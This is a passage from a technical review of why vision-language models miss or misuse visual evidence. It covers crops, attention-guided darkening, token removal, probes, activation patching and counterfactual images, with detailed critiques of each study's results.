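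At the higher limit, replacing DeepEyes' crops with noise lowered its score by only one question. The model often gave its answer before cropping the image, then treated the close-up as confirmation. In one example, it cropped the correct logo and still got its color wrong.

In experiments by Ge and colleagues, a crop of the true region raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model from which DeepEyes was trained, to 93.7 percent. The crop seems to have provided useful detail that the model did not get from the full picture. DeepEyes reached only 87.5 percent with such a crop. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different procedures, but it suggests that DeepEyes failed to use available information.

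CoF-sft uses its crops. Noise lowered its accuracy by 4.7 to 6.3 points, and the true region raised it by 11.0 points at the lower token limit. Many of its errors seem to come from requesting the wrong region. Zhao and colleagues describe the effects as small in both models, which understates them for CoF-sft.

Zhao and colleagues think models learn to ignore crops because, in training, the full picture already shows the same content at the same resolution, so the model can earn its reward without using the crop. To remove this shortcut, they shrink the full picture until the model's answer changes, but take the crop from the original. The crop then contains detail that the model can't get from the shrunken picture.

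After this training, replacing the true crops with noise lowered accuracy on V* by 11.0 points, compared with 3.2 for a model trained in the usual way. With the model's own crops, accuracy was 78.0 percent instead of 72.3. Its answers improved because it made better use of the crops, even though its boxes matched the true regions less closely. On V* questions about an object's attributes, their average intersection over union was 25.7 percent instead of 39.1, because the model had learned to request larger crops.

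## Dimming or removing the rest of the image

When cropping improves an answer, the cause could be finer detail or less competition from the rest of the image. Researchers can separate the two by leaving the evidence unchanged and either darkening the rest of the image before the vision encoder processes it or deleting the other image tokens afterward. Neither method adds pixels, so a gain can't come from finer detail and instead points to a selection failure.

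### Darkening what the model does not attend to

Liu and colleagues, who had found attention on the evidence behind many wrong answers, built a method to help models use that evidence. Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA) records where the model attends, darkens the rest of the picture and asks the question again. It requires no training:

1. **Choose the layers.** On about 100 annotated questions, rank the layers by how well their attention locates the evidence (AUROC), and keep the top tenth. This happens once per model.
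2. **Average their maps.** For a new question, run the model up to its first answer token and average the attention maps of the chosen layers.
3. **Remove isolated peaks.** If a patch has more than ten times the attention of its brightest neighbor, replace its value with the average of its neighbors.
4. **Smooth the map.** Blur it so that the picture gets no hard edges between light and dark.
5. **Darken the picture.** Multiply the color values of each pixel $p$ by a factor that depends on the map:

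$$\hat I_p=\bigl(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,e_p\bigr)\,I_p$$

Here $I_p$ is the original value, $e_p$ is the smoothed attention at that pixel, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of its brightness that a pixel keeps if it gets no attention. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. If the map runs from 0 to 1, a pixel with a value of 200 stays at 200 where $e_p=1$, falls to 140 where $e_p=0.4$, and falls to 100 where $e_p=0$. The background remains visible at half its brightness. (The paper's text describes a larger $\alpha$ as making the background darker, the reverse of the formula, but at 0.5 both readings give the same picture.)

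The third step probably removes some attention sinks, but it would miss two equally bright sinks next to each other, because neither is ten times brighter than its neighbor.

The highlighted area may be much larger than the evidence. The paper sets the width of the blur to half the picture's shorter side, but calls this the standard deviation in one place and the size of the blurring window in another. If it is the standard deviation, pixels 500 away from a single bright spot in a picture 1,000 pixels wide would keep about 80 percent of their brightness. If it is the window size, the highlight would be much smaller.

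### Gains in eight models

The table shows exact match averaged over the same four text benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used in their attention analysis.

| Model | Source of the attention map | Original picture | VEA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | 11.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 54.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | itself | 73.4 | 78.4 | 4.9 |
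| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | itself | 69.3 | 75.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | itself | 56.6 | 61.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | itself | 69.3 | 75.3 | 6.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 83.2 | 3.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 82.9 | 3.6 |

The average gain is 5.7 points, but only four of the eight models used their own attention maps. The other four, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, used maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B because extracting their own took more memory than the researchers' GPU had. Gains in those four models, including the largest, show that a model can benefit when a different model locates the evidence, but not that it had located the evidence itself. The four models with their own maps still gained 5.5 points on average.

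The largest gain is also uneven. LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved by 26.9 points on TextVQA and by 2.5 to 10.3 points on the other three benchmarks.

Part of the improvement could come from the prompt. With the darkened picture, the model receives the instruction "Only use words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region", a useful hint when most answers are words copied from the image. Liu and colleagues don't report testing this instruction with the original picture. They did test a more general instruction to focus on the relevant evidence, which raised exact match by only 0.1 points on average.

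They also don't report what happens when VEA darkens the evidence and highlights something else. One of the methods they compare with VEA comes closest to such a control, though unintentionally. It masks the picture according to attention in the final layer, which in Gemma-3-4B located the evidence no better than chance (an AUROC of 51.2). Exact match still rose by 1.3 points and F1, which measures word overlap, by 5.9. VEA raised them by 4.6 and 7.3 in the same model. So much of the F1 gain in this model may not depend on highlighting the right region, while most of the gain in exact match probably does.

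Another comparison method leaves the image unchanged and has the model describe it before answering. This raised exact match by 3.6 points on average, almost two-thirds of VEA's gain.

The ablations suggest that how VEA darkens the picture matters about as much as where. The full method scored 73.4 in exact match. The score fell to 70.9 without the removal of isolated peaks, to 71.0 without the choice of layers, and to 68.3 without smoothing. Smoothing had the largest effect even though it adds no information about where the evidence is. Liu and colleagues think that a patchwork of light and dark squares makes the picture harder to understand.

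Even if a gain depended entirely on the right region, it would not show whether the competition had taken place in the vision encoder or in the language model. The encoder processes the darkened picture from scratch, so a darker background can change the vectors of the evidence tokens before the language model selects anything.

### Removing tokens after encoding

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by removing some of the image tokens after the encoder had processed the whole picture. They passed the remaining tokens to the language model unchanged. These tokens kept their original positions, so the model could still use them to determine whether one object was to the left of another.

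They tested Qwen3.5-4B in thinking mode on 524 multiple-choice questions, 191 from V* and 333 from TreeBench. The table shows its accuracy.

| Image tokens the model received | V* | TreeBench | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.8 | 46.5 | 60.1 |
| Only those in the evidence box | 77.5 | 51.1 | 60.7 |
| Only an equal area elsewhere | 44.5 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| All, plus a second copy of the evidence tokens | 83.8 | 47.7 | 60.9 |
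| All, plus a second copy of tokens from elsewhere | 80.6 | 45.6 | 58.4 |

The model did as well with only the evidence tokens as with the full image, although these tokens usually cover a small part of it. With tokens from an equal area elsewhere, it scored 38.0 percent, close to the 37.0 percent it scored when the researchers hid the evidence in the picture itself.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the encoder preserves small evidence but the model has trouble picking it out. The table supports the first claim for the questions the model can answer, since it can still answer most of them from the evidence tokens alone. The table gives less support to the second claim. If other image tokens regularly kept the model from picking out the evidence, removing them should have raised accuracy, but the model answered only three more questions correctly. It still got 39 percent wrong when only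 the tokens inside the evidence box remained.

The overall figure combines two opposite changes. The model answered 12 fewer questions correctly on V* and 15 more on TreeBench, where a question often involves several objects. Removing the other tokens may have fixed many selection failures while making questions that depended on context harder, but the net changes can't show how many questions were affected in each way.

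Adding a second copy of the evidence tokens made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needs better selection, not more evidence, but a second copy adds few tokens compared with the rest of the image. A 4K photograph produces about 8,100 image tokens. If 20 of them cover the evidence and a head spreads its attention evenly, the evidence gets 0.25 percent of the head's image attention, or 0.49 percent with the copy. Removing the other image tokens raises this to 100 percent, so removal is a much stronger change than duplication.

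### Comparing selection with resolution

Stronger evidence of selection failures comes from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 499 computer-generated scenes with small objects. Wang and colleagues compared several inputs with the full image:

| Input | Change in accuracy (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the evidence tokens | +16.8 | 12.6 to 21.0 |
| A newly encoded crop of the evidence | +27.7 | 23.2 to 32.1 |
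| Full image plus a second copy of the evidence tokens | +1.8 | −1.0 to 4.8 |
| Full image twice | +1.8 | not given |
| Full image plus a random crop | +0.2 | not given |

The first gain fits a selection failure, because the language model had already received all of these tokens. The further 10.9 points from the crop fit a resolution failure. On these scenes, removing the rest of the image accounts for about 60 percent of the crop's total gain.

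However, the split depends on the order of the two changes, because a weak signal may become readable either when the other tokens are removed or when the signal gets stronger. If finer encoding had come first, it might have fixed many of the errors that the comparison attributes to selection, and removing the other tokens might then have added little. Finer encoding adds 10.9 points after the other tokens are removed, but it could fix more errors than that by itself.

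The description of the experiment also doesn't specify whether the crop replaced the full image or was added to it. If it was added, the competing tokens were still there, and the crop's tokens may have helped partly by outnumbering them.

The proportions would differ for other pictures. In the shrunken photographs that Ge and colleagues used, an enlarged crop fixed far more errors than the target's existing tokens did, so low resolution was the larger problem.

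On V*, Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 9.9 points (95 percent interval 3.7 to 16.8) when it received only the evidence tokens, although the same model had gained 16.8 points on the synthetic scenes. Objects in computer-generated scenes may have little to do with their surroundings, whereas in a photograph the surroundings help to identify a small object, as a leash and someone holding it can help a person recognize a few brown pixels as a dog. The synthetic result therefore shows that selection failures can be common, but not that they are common in photographs.

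### What the evidence tokens already contain

One objection to these experiments is that the encoder has already mixed information from the rest of the picture into the evidence tokens. Removing the other tokens therefore doesn't remove all of their information, and the token for the dog, for example, may still reflect the leash.

This makes the token test different from a crop, in which the encoder never receives the surroundings. The difference weakens the claim that the evidence region alone is enough to answer the question. The finding that removing tokens helped on the synthetic scenes still stands, because the evidence tokens had the same mixed content before and after the removal.

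Mixing could also have spread the evidence over the whole image, in which case tokens from elsewhere should have been fairly useful. Qwen3.5-4B was about as accurate with them as with a picture whose evidence was hidden, so little of the evidence seems to have reached them. But those tokens were a small sample of the image, and some of the detail could have been in tokens just outside the box. That would be another reason for the losses on V*.

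A more serious objection is that the researchers chose what to keep, as they did with crops of the true region. A gain could therefore mean that the model had found the evidence but couldn't isolate it, or that it had never found it. VEA is less open to this objection, at least in the four models that used their own maps, because their own attention determined what stayed bright.

### Telling the model where to look without removing anything

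Researchers can separate these two explanations by telling the model where the evidence is while leaving the distractions in place. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) did this with whole images. It took questions about a single picture and included up to five other pictures unrelated to the question.

Adding five distractors lowered the average accuracy of three models over five benchmarks by 13.3 points. Solid black images of the same size lowered it by only 3.2 points, so most of the drop came from what the distractors showed, not from the longer input.

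When asked which of the six pictures mattered, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly 82 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. But naming the right picture in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points the model had lost. When the model chose correctly and the researchers then removed the other pictures, its accuracy recovered fully.

Knowing where to look helped little while the other pictures were present, so a gain from removing them doesn't necessarily mean the model had failed to find the evidence.

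Huynh and colleagues traced part of the interference to the text tokens. They took 2,323 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly from one picture but not with five distractors, and blocked attention to the distractors in layers 9 to 17:

- Stopping all text tokens from attending to the distractors fixed 47 percent of the errors. It spoiled only 5 percent of the answers that had been right in both conditions.
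- Stopping only the last token, where the answer starts, fixed 3 percent.

So most of the interference had reached the text before the model began to answer. Content from the irrelevant pictures passes into the question's tokens and from there to the last token. An attention map drawn from the last token alone would not show this.

The relevant picture can stand out and still receive less attention than the distractors combined. With five distractors, it received 23 to 39 percent of the question words' attention to images, averaged over layers, compared with an even share of 17 percent.

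Extra pictures may interfere differently from the background of a single photograph, because the encoder processes that background together with the evidence. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that distractors within the same picture, placed on an enlarged canvas, also lower accuracy, although the models mention them in only about a quarter of their reasoning texts.

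### Checking the tokens for the missing detail

Removing tokens is an indirect test of whether the image tokens contain the answer. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) checked the tokens directly in cases where LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave wrong answers about an object's color, material or shape.

Suppose the question is about a red traffic light and the model answers "green". The researchers take the vectors of the image tokens inside the traffic light's box and pass them through the part of the model that normally converts a vector into scores for possible next words. If "red" ranks above nine of ten other color words, the token gets a score of 0.9. A simple classifier uses these scores from all layers to predict whether the tokens contain the color. A similar classifier predicts whether they contain the object. Image tokens come before the question and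 can't attend to it, so any information the classifiers detect comes from the picture.

By this test, the tokens contained the necessary information in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. The classifiers can be wrong, for example by detecting red because traffic lights are often red. To allow for this, Veikherman and colleagues repeated the test with the evidence made harder to see, and derived a lower bound:

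$$\text{share encoded}\;\ge\;1-\frac{P(\text{nothing found})}{P(\text{nothing found when the evidence is weakened})}$$

Suppose the classifiers find nothing in 15 percent of the errors, and in 60 percent once the evidence is weakened. The lower bound is then $1-0.15/0.60=0.75$. This assumes that the classifiers find nothing at least as often when the information is missing as when the evidence is weakened. The reported lower bounds were 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen.

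If the bounds hold, resolution failures can explain only a minority of these errors. This may not apply to tiny letters or distant objects, which lose much more detail in encoding. The figures also don't distinguish selection failures from location or readout failures.

Veikherman and colleagues then increased the models' attention to the object's region without removing any of the image or its tokens. This corrected errors twice as often when the classifiers had found the necessary information as when they hadn't. So for some errors, the information was there but the model had given it too little weight. Errors that persist despite the extra attention could arise later, in readout, or the classifiers could have detected information that wasn't there.

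## When the evidence is read but the answer does not follow

Readout failures are easiest to suspect when a picture contradicts what a model has learned to expect. For example, a model shown a picture of a dog with five legs answers "4". If this is a readout failure, some heads attend to the extra leg and information about it reaches the later layers, but the model still gives the usual number.

An attention map can't show whether the leg's content reached that point. The evidence has to come from the model's internal vectors, preferably from experiments that change them.

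### Altered animals, logos and flags

The dog comes from a benchmark of 1,392 pictures by Vo and colleagues, which also includes Adidas logos with four stripes and flags with one star or stripe too many or too few. Five commercial models from the first half of 2025 answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17 percent, and 76 percent of their answers were what common knowledge would suggest. They answered correctly for 1.0 percent of the birds and 2.5 percent of the mammals with an extra leg, and for 0.4 percent of the altered car logos.

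Low resolution is an unlikely cause, because an extra leg is large and varying the image width between 384 and 1,152 pixels made little difference. Competition from the rest of the picture is harder to rule out, because masking the background raised accuracy by 21 points, nearly doubling it. The background may prompt the usual answer, as when a shoe makes a logo recognizable as Adidas, or it may add tokens that compete with the stripes.

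Some of the benchmark's errors don't depend on outside knowledge. In one task, the number of marks in each cell of a grid follows a pattern, except in one cell. When asked about that cell, models often gave the number that the pattern predicts. A head that mixed in content from neighboring cells would produce the same mistake, so the error could be a selection failure.

A causal experiment on a picture of a one-legged swan also points to selection. When asked how many legs the swan had, Qwen3-VL put nearly all its probability on "2". In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), researchers decoded the image tokens into words, identified the tokens that suggested the usual answer, and stopped the answer tokens from attending to them. Probability then shifted to "1". The single leg was apparently readable from the remaining tokens, but the blocked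 tokens had outweighed them. This is only one picture, though, and blocking cues for "2" might favor "1" even without good evidence for it.

Models also treat altered optical illusions as if they were the familiar originals. Vo and colleagues changed classic illusions so that the correct answer reversed, for example by giving different sizes to two circles that are normally the same size. The models tended to give the well-known answer to both versions, so their overall accuracy was at chance. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) likewise found that many models keep the same answer after such a change.

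These results show that expectations influence answers, but not where in the model this happens. The few attention maps that Vo and colleagues drew can't determine the location either.

### Redrawing the picture from the model's vectors

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal representation of the image retains the extra leg. They took the final-layer vectors of the image tokens from three small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, and trained an image generator to reconstruct pictures from such vectors. They then gave the models pictures of the altered animals, on which all three score close to zero. Two people counted the legs in the reconstructed pictures and found the altered number in 93 to 98 percent of them.

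An image generator can invent details. *Do You Remember?* (2026) reports pictures of faces that seemed to show structure preserved in a language model's vectors, but a control experiment traced that structure to what the generator had learned about faces. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training their generator only on ordinary pictures. It would have drawn dogs with four legs based on that training alone, so the fifth leg must have come from the vectors.

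That largely rules out a resolution failure for these pictures, but it is weaker evidence that information about the extra leg reached the answer. The model produces its answer from the vector of the last prompt token, and nothing in the model uses the final-layer vectors of the image tokens. Information about the leg could stay in the image tokens through every layer without any head copying it elsewhere. The generator also has an easier task, since it only has to draw five legs, while the model has to count them.

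A comparison with text suggests that this remaining work matters. The researchers collected 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge and wrote a sentence stating what each one shows. When told to follow the evidence, six models did so for 73.9 percent of the sentences but only 45.7 percent of the pictures. When told to ignore the evidence and answer from general knowledge, they succeeded about equally often with sentences and pictures (69.5 and 68.9 percent).

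The expected answer is the same for the picture and the sentence, so its strength alone can't explain why the model wrongly gives that answer more often with pictures. The sentence states the conclusion outright, but the model has to work it out from the picture. Some errors may therefore occur because the model never works out that there are five legs, rather than because it gets that number and then discards it.

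### Visual information that the language model leaves unused

A similar gap appears in tasks where common knowledge suggests no particular answer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open vision-language models with their own vision encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and matching points between two pictures. The full models often performed near chance, far below the accuracy the researchers got by reading answers directly from the encoders' vectors.

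*Hidden in plain sight* tested three explanations for these wrong answers, and the one that best fit the results was that the language model makes poor use of the visual information. Fine-tuning the language model improved results more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector. The information did not seem to fade on its way through the language model, because classifiers that Fu, Bonnen and colleagues trained on each layer were about as accurate as classifiers trained on the encoder's output. Prompt wording did not seem to be the main problem either, since training extra vectors to go with the prompt helped only a little.

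The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the language model usually has far more weights than the other two parts and so has more room to learn. Reading the encoder directly also gives researchers an advantage, because they supply a procedure for the task, such as finding the most similar pair of vectors, while the vision-language model must have learned one. The model may leave the encoder's information unused because it never performs the computation that requires it.

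### What a probe can establish

The classifiers in *Hidden in plain sight* and the image generator are both probes, separate networks that researchers train to read information from a model's vectors. The standard objection is that a probe can read information the model never uses. For example, a vector may contain the color of a sign even though no head's value matrix extracts that color.

A failed probe is just as inconclusive. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found that linear probes could read little about objects from the end of one model's vision encoder, but much more from the next component. That component's only input was the encoder's output, so the information must have been there in a form the probes couldn't read.

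A study of counting shows how hard it is to infer a cause from probe results. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) gave four models pictures of one to nine objects. They trained probes on the vector of the last text token, which is closer to the answer than the image tokens are. Most kinds of probe recovered the true count with scores above 80 percent, and in earlier layers than probes that predicted the model's own answer.

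One of the models, InternVL2-4B, counted correctly only about 40 percent of the time. If a probe recovers the count for 80 of 100 pictures and the model answers 40 correctly, the probe must be right on at least 40 of the 60 pictures the model gets wrong. In those cases, information about the true count would have reached the position where the answer starts.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers changed the vector $x$ of the last prompt token in InternVL2-1B:

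$$\tilde x=x+\alpha\cdot\text{scale}(x)\cdot\frac{w_{\text{true}}-w_{\text{given}}}{\lVert w_{\text{true}}-w_{\text{given}}\rVert}$$

Here $w_{\text{true}}$ and $w_{\text{given}}$ are the probe's directions for the true count and for the model's wrong answer, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and the scale factor keeps the change in proportion to the vector. This change raised accuracy from about 27 to 46 percent on one set of pictures and by 6 to 8 points on two others. Pushing the vector in random directions never improved accuracy.

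This shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model had the right count, because the researchers used the true count to choose the direction. If the picture has six objects and the model answers "five", the researchers push the vector from "five" toward "six". A better control would push it toward a wrong number, such as eight. If the model then answered "eight" just as readily, the experiment would only show how to write a number into the vector.

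A more convincing test is to help the model use the information it has without supplying the answer. Veikherman and colleagues did this by increasing attention to the object, which gave away its location but not the answer, such as its color. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where their probe had found the necessary information, and 12 percent of the rest. The difference suggests that the probe often detected information the model could use, although about three-quarters of the errors with detected information remained.

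### Following the evidence to the answer

The most detailed attempt to trace the evidence through the later layers comes from Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*. They tested 11 open models on pictures that defy common sense, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where one would expect a parrot. For each picture they compared the scores $z$ that the model gives the two answers before it converts them into probabilities:

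$$\text{margin}=z_{\text{eagle}}-z_{\text{parrot}}$$

A positive margin means that the model favors the answer shown in the picture over the expected one. The researchers kept only cases where the model would choose the expected answer without the picture. In 64 to 82 percent of these, depending on the model, it chose the answer shown in the picture. Models therefore give the expected answer much less often here than with the altered animals, perhaps because naming an eagle is easier than counting legs.

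The outcome depends on how clear the picture is and how strong the expectation is. The researchers describe the probability $P$ that the picture wins with

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a\ln\tau-b\,\pi+c$$

where $\tau$ measures clarity (1 for a clean picture, less for a blurred one) and $\pi$ measures how strongly the model favors the expected answer without the picture, relative to the average case. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, $a$ is 0.31 and $b$ is 0.22. The picture wins about 73 percent of the time when it is clean. Blur that lowers $\tau$ to 0.1 reduces the left side by $0.31\times 2.30\approx 0.71$, which brings the picture's chance of winning down to about 57 percent.

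So poor resolution and poor readout can both contribute to the same error. A slightly blurred eagle may still carry enough information for the model to override a weak expectation, but not a strong one. These are only tendencies, because the two factors together explain just 3 to 10 percent of the variation between cases.

Vankadaru and DuTell used activation patching to find where the evidence is at each depth. They ran the model on the original picture and replaced some of the model's vectors with those from a gray version, in which the evidence is weaker. If replacing the vectors at one position lowers the margin as much as graying the whole picture does, the evidence was at that position.

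In the earliest layers, the whole effect came from the image tokens. In the late layers, most of it came from the position where the answer starts. The shift happened between 53 and 74 percent of the way through the model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it was at 58 percent, or around layer 19 of 32. The two heads that Kang and colleagues selected most often in that model are in layer 14, so their maps seem to show a step before most of this evidence has reached the answer.

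The share of the effect that passes through the words of the question varies between models, from almost nothing in Fuyu-8B to more than half in Gemma-3-12B. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that after researchers corrupted the picture, restoring only the text tokens' vectors from a run with the intact picture could be enough for the model to find the correct answer.

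Patching shows that evidence about the picture reaches the later layers. But the results average over cases in which the model's answer followed the picture and cases in which it didn't, so they don't show that the evidence reached those layers whenever the answer didn't follow the picture.

Amplifying heads provides stronger evidence. Vankadaru and DuTell chose the 20 heads whose outputs push most strongly toward the answer shown in the picture, then tripled each output's deviation from its average. Unlike the counting experiment, this only magnifies what the heads already carry for that picture. It reversed 12 to 33 percent of the cases in which the model had given the expected answer instead of the one shown, and amplifying random heads reversed fewer in eight of nine models. In the reversed cases, the heads probably already carried evidence for the picture's answer, but too weakly to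 change the model's response.

The method doesn't work as a general fix. On a second set of pictures, the chosen heads did better than random ones in only five of nine models, and amplifying them made too many correct answers wrong.

Sharpening the object or raising its contrast never reliably raised the picture's win rate in nine models, and cropping to the object lowered it in eight of them. Cropping should have helped if the main problem were a lack of detail or competition from the background. When the researchers strongly blurred the pictures, restoring the object alone did help, by 10 to 35 points. The errors that remain with a clear picture seem to arise later in the model's processing.

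Li and colleagues also found a way to influence, from inside the model, whether its answer follows the picture or general knowledge. In six models, they located a narrow band of layers where the last token's vector determines this choice, and they learned a single direction in that vector that controls it. They scored a model as correct on a picture only if it could give both answers on demand. Models met this standard for 14.7 percent of the pictures with instructions in the prompt, 37.7 percent with the vector set along the learned direction, and 5.9 percent with a random direction.

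The setting that favors the picture is the same number for every picture, so it can't contain the particular answer. When it makes a model choose "desert" for an Eiffel Tower surrounded by sand, the model should already have had the information about the sand. But the scoring compares only two answers, so a change that merely suppressed "city" would also leave "desert" with the higher score. The same limitation applies to the amplified heads, since a reversed margin also involves only two answers.

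### Recognizing the object but missing the fact

Readout can also fail when no expectation competes with the picture. To say when the actor in a photograph was born, a model has to recognize the actor and then recall a fact. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted such errors in four open models with a series of tests:

1. Ask whether the picture shows the right person or thing by name, and repeat the question with three wrong names of the same kind. The model passes if it says yes only to the right name.
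2. If it passes but gets the original question wrong, ask again with the name included, as in "What year was Tom Cruise born?"
3. If it now answers correctly, it knew the fact but couldn't reach it from the picture. If it is still wrong, it probably doesn't know the fact.

Earlier studies that the paper reviews suggest that the model can fail to recall a fact it knows about the actor because it recognizes him or her too late. Recognition happens only in the later layers, after the layers that recall facts about people. Having the model write the name before it answers improves accuracy, presumably because the name then goes through all the layers from the start.

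The recognition test is easy to pass because it supplies the correct name and uses random wrong alternatives. A model could confirm that an insect is a pale tussock moth, and reject the names of three unrelated insects, without being able to name the moth on its own. Some errors that look like failures to retrieve a fact may therefore be failures to recognize the object.

The researchers also trained probes to predict, before the model answered, what kind of error it would make. The image tokens' vectors were best for predicting whether the model would recognize the object, and the vectors at the end of the prompt were better for predicting whether it would answer correctly. But the probes had trouble distinguishing errors where the model couldn't reach a fact it knew, which are the closest to a readout failure, from errors where it didn't know the fact.

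Using the probes to choose a remedy for each question raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. This gain overstates how well the probes diagnose errors, because some remedies tell the model what the object is or give it the missing fact.

### Heads that find objects and heads that relate them

To say where two objects are relative to each other, a model must take another step after locating them. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a box around each of two objects and to choose the relation between them from four options, such as "left of" and "behind". They used 614 simple photographs of household objects and furniture.

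LLaVA-1.5-7B chose the right relation 24.8 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Yet Kang and colleagues located described objects in more than 80 percent of RefCOCO pictures using only three of the same model's heads. The two tests used different pictures, but the results suggest that a model can have good localization heads and still be unable to use positions to answer questions.

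Qwen2.5-VL-7B is good at both tasks, so it is more informative about how they depend on each other. The researchers replaced the target object's image tokens with an average vector from many pictures. In the table, the score for finding the target is the average success rate at three levels of strictness.

| Image tokens replaced | Finding the target | Judging the relation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 96.1 |
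| Those on the target | 19.6 | 94.8 |
| Those on the target and a margin of one token | 2.6 | 89.7 |
| The same number as in the row above, chosen at random | 83.3 | 94.5 |

The model could no longer draw an accurate box but still judged the relation almost as well as before. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* concludes that judging relations requires only a rough layout, not precise boundaries.

Some of these answers may have a simpler explanation. The researchers replaced only one object at a time, and the position of the other can reveal the relation. If a photograph shows two objects and the cup is on the left, the missing plate is probably to its right. The surrounding tokens may also still describe the missing object, since the encoder mixes information between patches. When the researchers instead stopped later tokens from attending to the objects' tokens in every layer, relation accuracy fell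 much more.

They also looked for the heads behind each ability. They painted the target out of a picture, then copied the output of one head from the run with the original picture into the run without the target. For each head they computed

$$\text{mediation}=\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer more probability. If the loss is 0.5 with the original picture, 2.0 without the object and 1.7 after copying one head, that head restores $0.3/1.5=20$ percent of what was lost.

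In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ten most important heads for locating an object and the ten most important for judging a relation shared two heads. The top-50 lists shared three, about as many as two random lists of 50 would share, since the model has 784 heads. But the rankings are based on at most 50 pairs of pictures, and most heads that matter for locating had weak effects in this model, so some of the difference between the lists may be noise.

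The two abilities are linked, since setting the output of the top localization heads to zero also lowered relation accuracy sharply. Plausibly, some heads find the objects and others turn their positions into relations such as "left of" or "behind". If so, an attention map of the localization heads could look right even when the error arises in the heads that compare positions.

### Right answers without the object

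Models can also answer correctly when the evidence is gone. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) took POPE questions whose correct answer is "yes", such as whether a baseball glove is in the picture. They blacked out the object's pixels, blacked out the whole box around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table shows the percentage of the time each model still answered "yes".

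| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

Blacking out only the object leaves its outline, and a black shape on a player's hand may still be recognizable as a glove. Covering the object with a black box hides the outline but doesn't show that the glove is absent, so "yes" can still be a reasonable guess.

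Replacing the object is a fairer test, because the picture shows something else in its place. *Seeing without Looking* used only 117 such pictures, and the models still answered "yes" to between 27 and 63 percent of them. The rest of the scene evidently makes the object seem likely, and some models give this more weight than the replacement itself.

The object affected the models' output probabilities even when the answer stayed the same. Lan and colleagues compared the log probabilities of "yes" and "no". The difference shrank whenever they hid or replaced the object, but "yes" usually remained more likely. A right-or-wrong score does not show such changes until "no" becomes more likely than "yes".

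### Frontier models

The attention weights of the leading commercial models aren't public, so outside researchers can study only the models' answers. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions that people find easy, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. They kept a question only if three people independently gave the same correct answer and the text alone didn't reveal it.

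OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested. At least one of its three attempts was correct on 65.6 percent of all questions, 83.4 percent of those about telling similar things apart, and only 27.5 percent of those about counting. The researchers removed questions that models already answered easily, so these figures describe performance on hard cases, not typical performance.

Current models still make counting errors even when the image contains nothing misleading, such as a five-legged dog. Su and colleagues caution that a wrong answer doesn't reveal its cause. A model that miscounts eggs may have failed to separate them, lost track of some, or combined the right observations incorrectly.

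Vankadaru and DuTell's tests on frontier models are more specific because they changed the pictures. They used pictures with a surprising object, like the pirate's eagle, and gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon either a crop of that object or a random crop of the same size. The models gave the answer that matched the picture for 83 to 91 percent of the object crops and 30 to 51 percent of the random ones. Blur and noise also made all three models more likely to give the expected answer, as they had with the open models.

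## Where reasoning models read the image, and training heads to look there

Most of the attention maps described so far come from models that answer immediately, so researchers could read the maps at the answer or just before it. A model that reasons first may have attended to the evidence in the image thousands of tokens earlier and described it in its reasoning. It can then answer by copying from that text.

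### Reading at the facts, not at the answer

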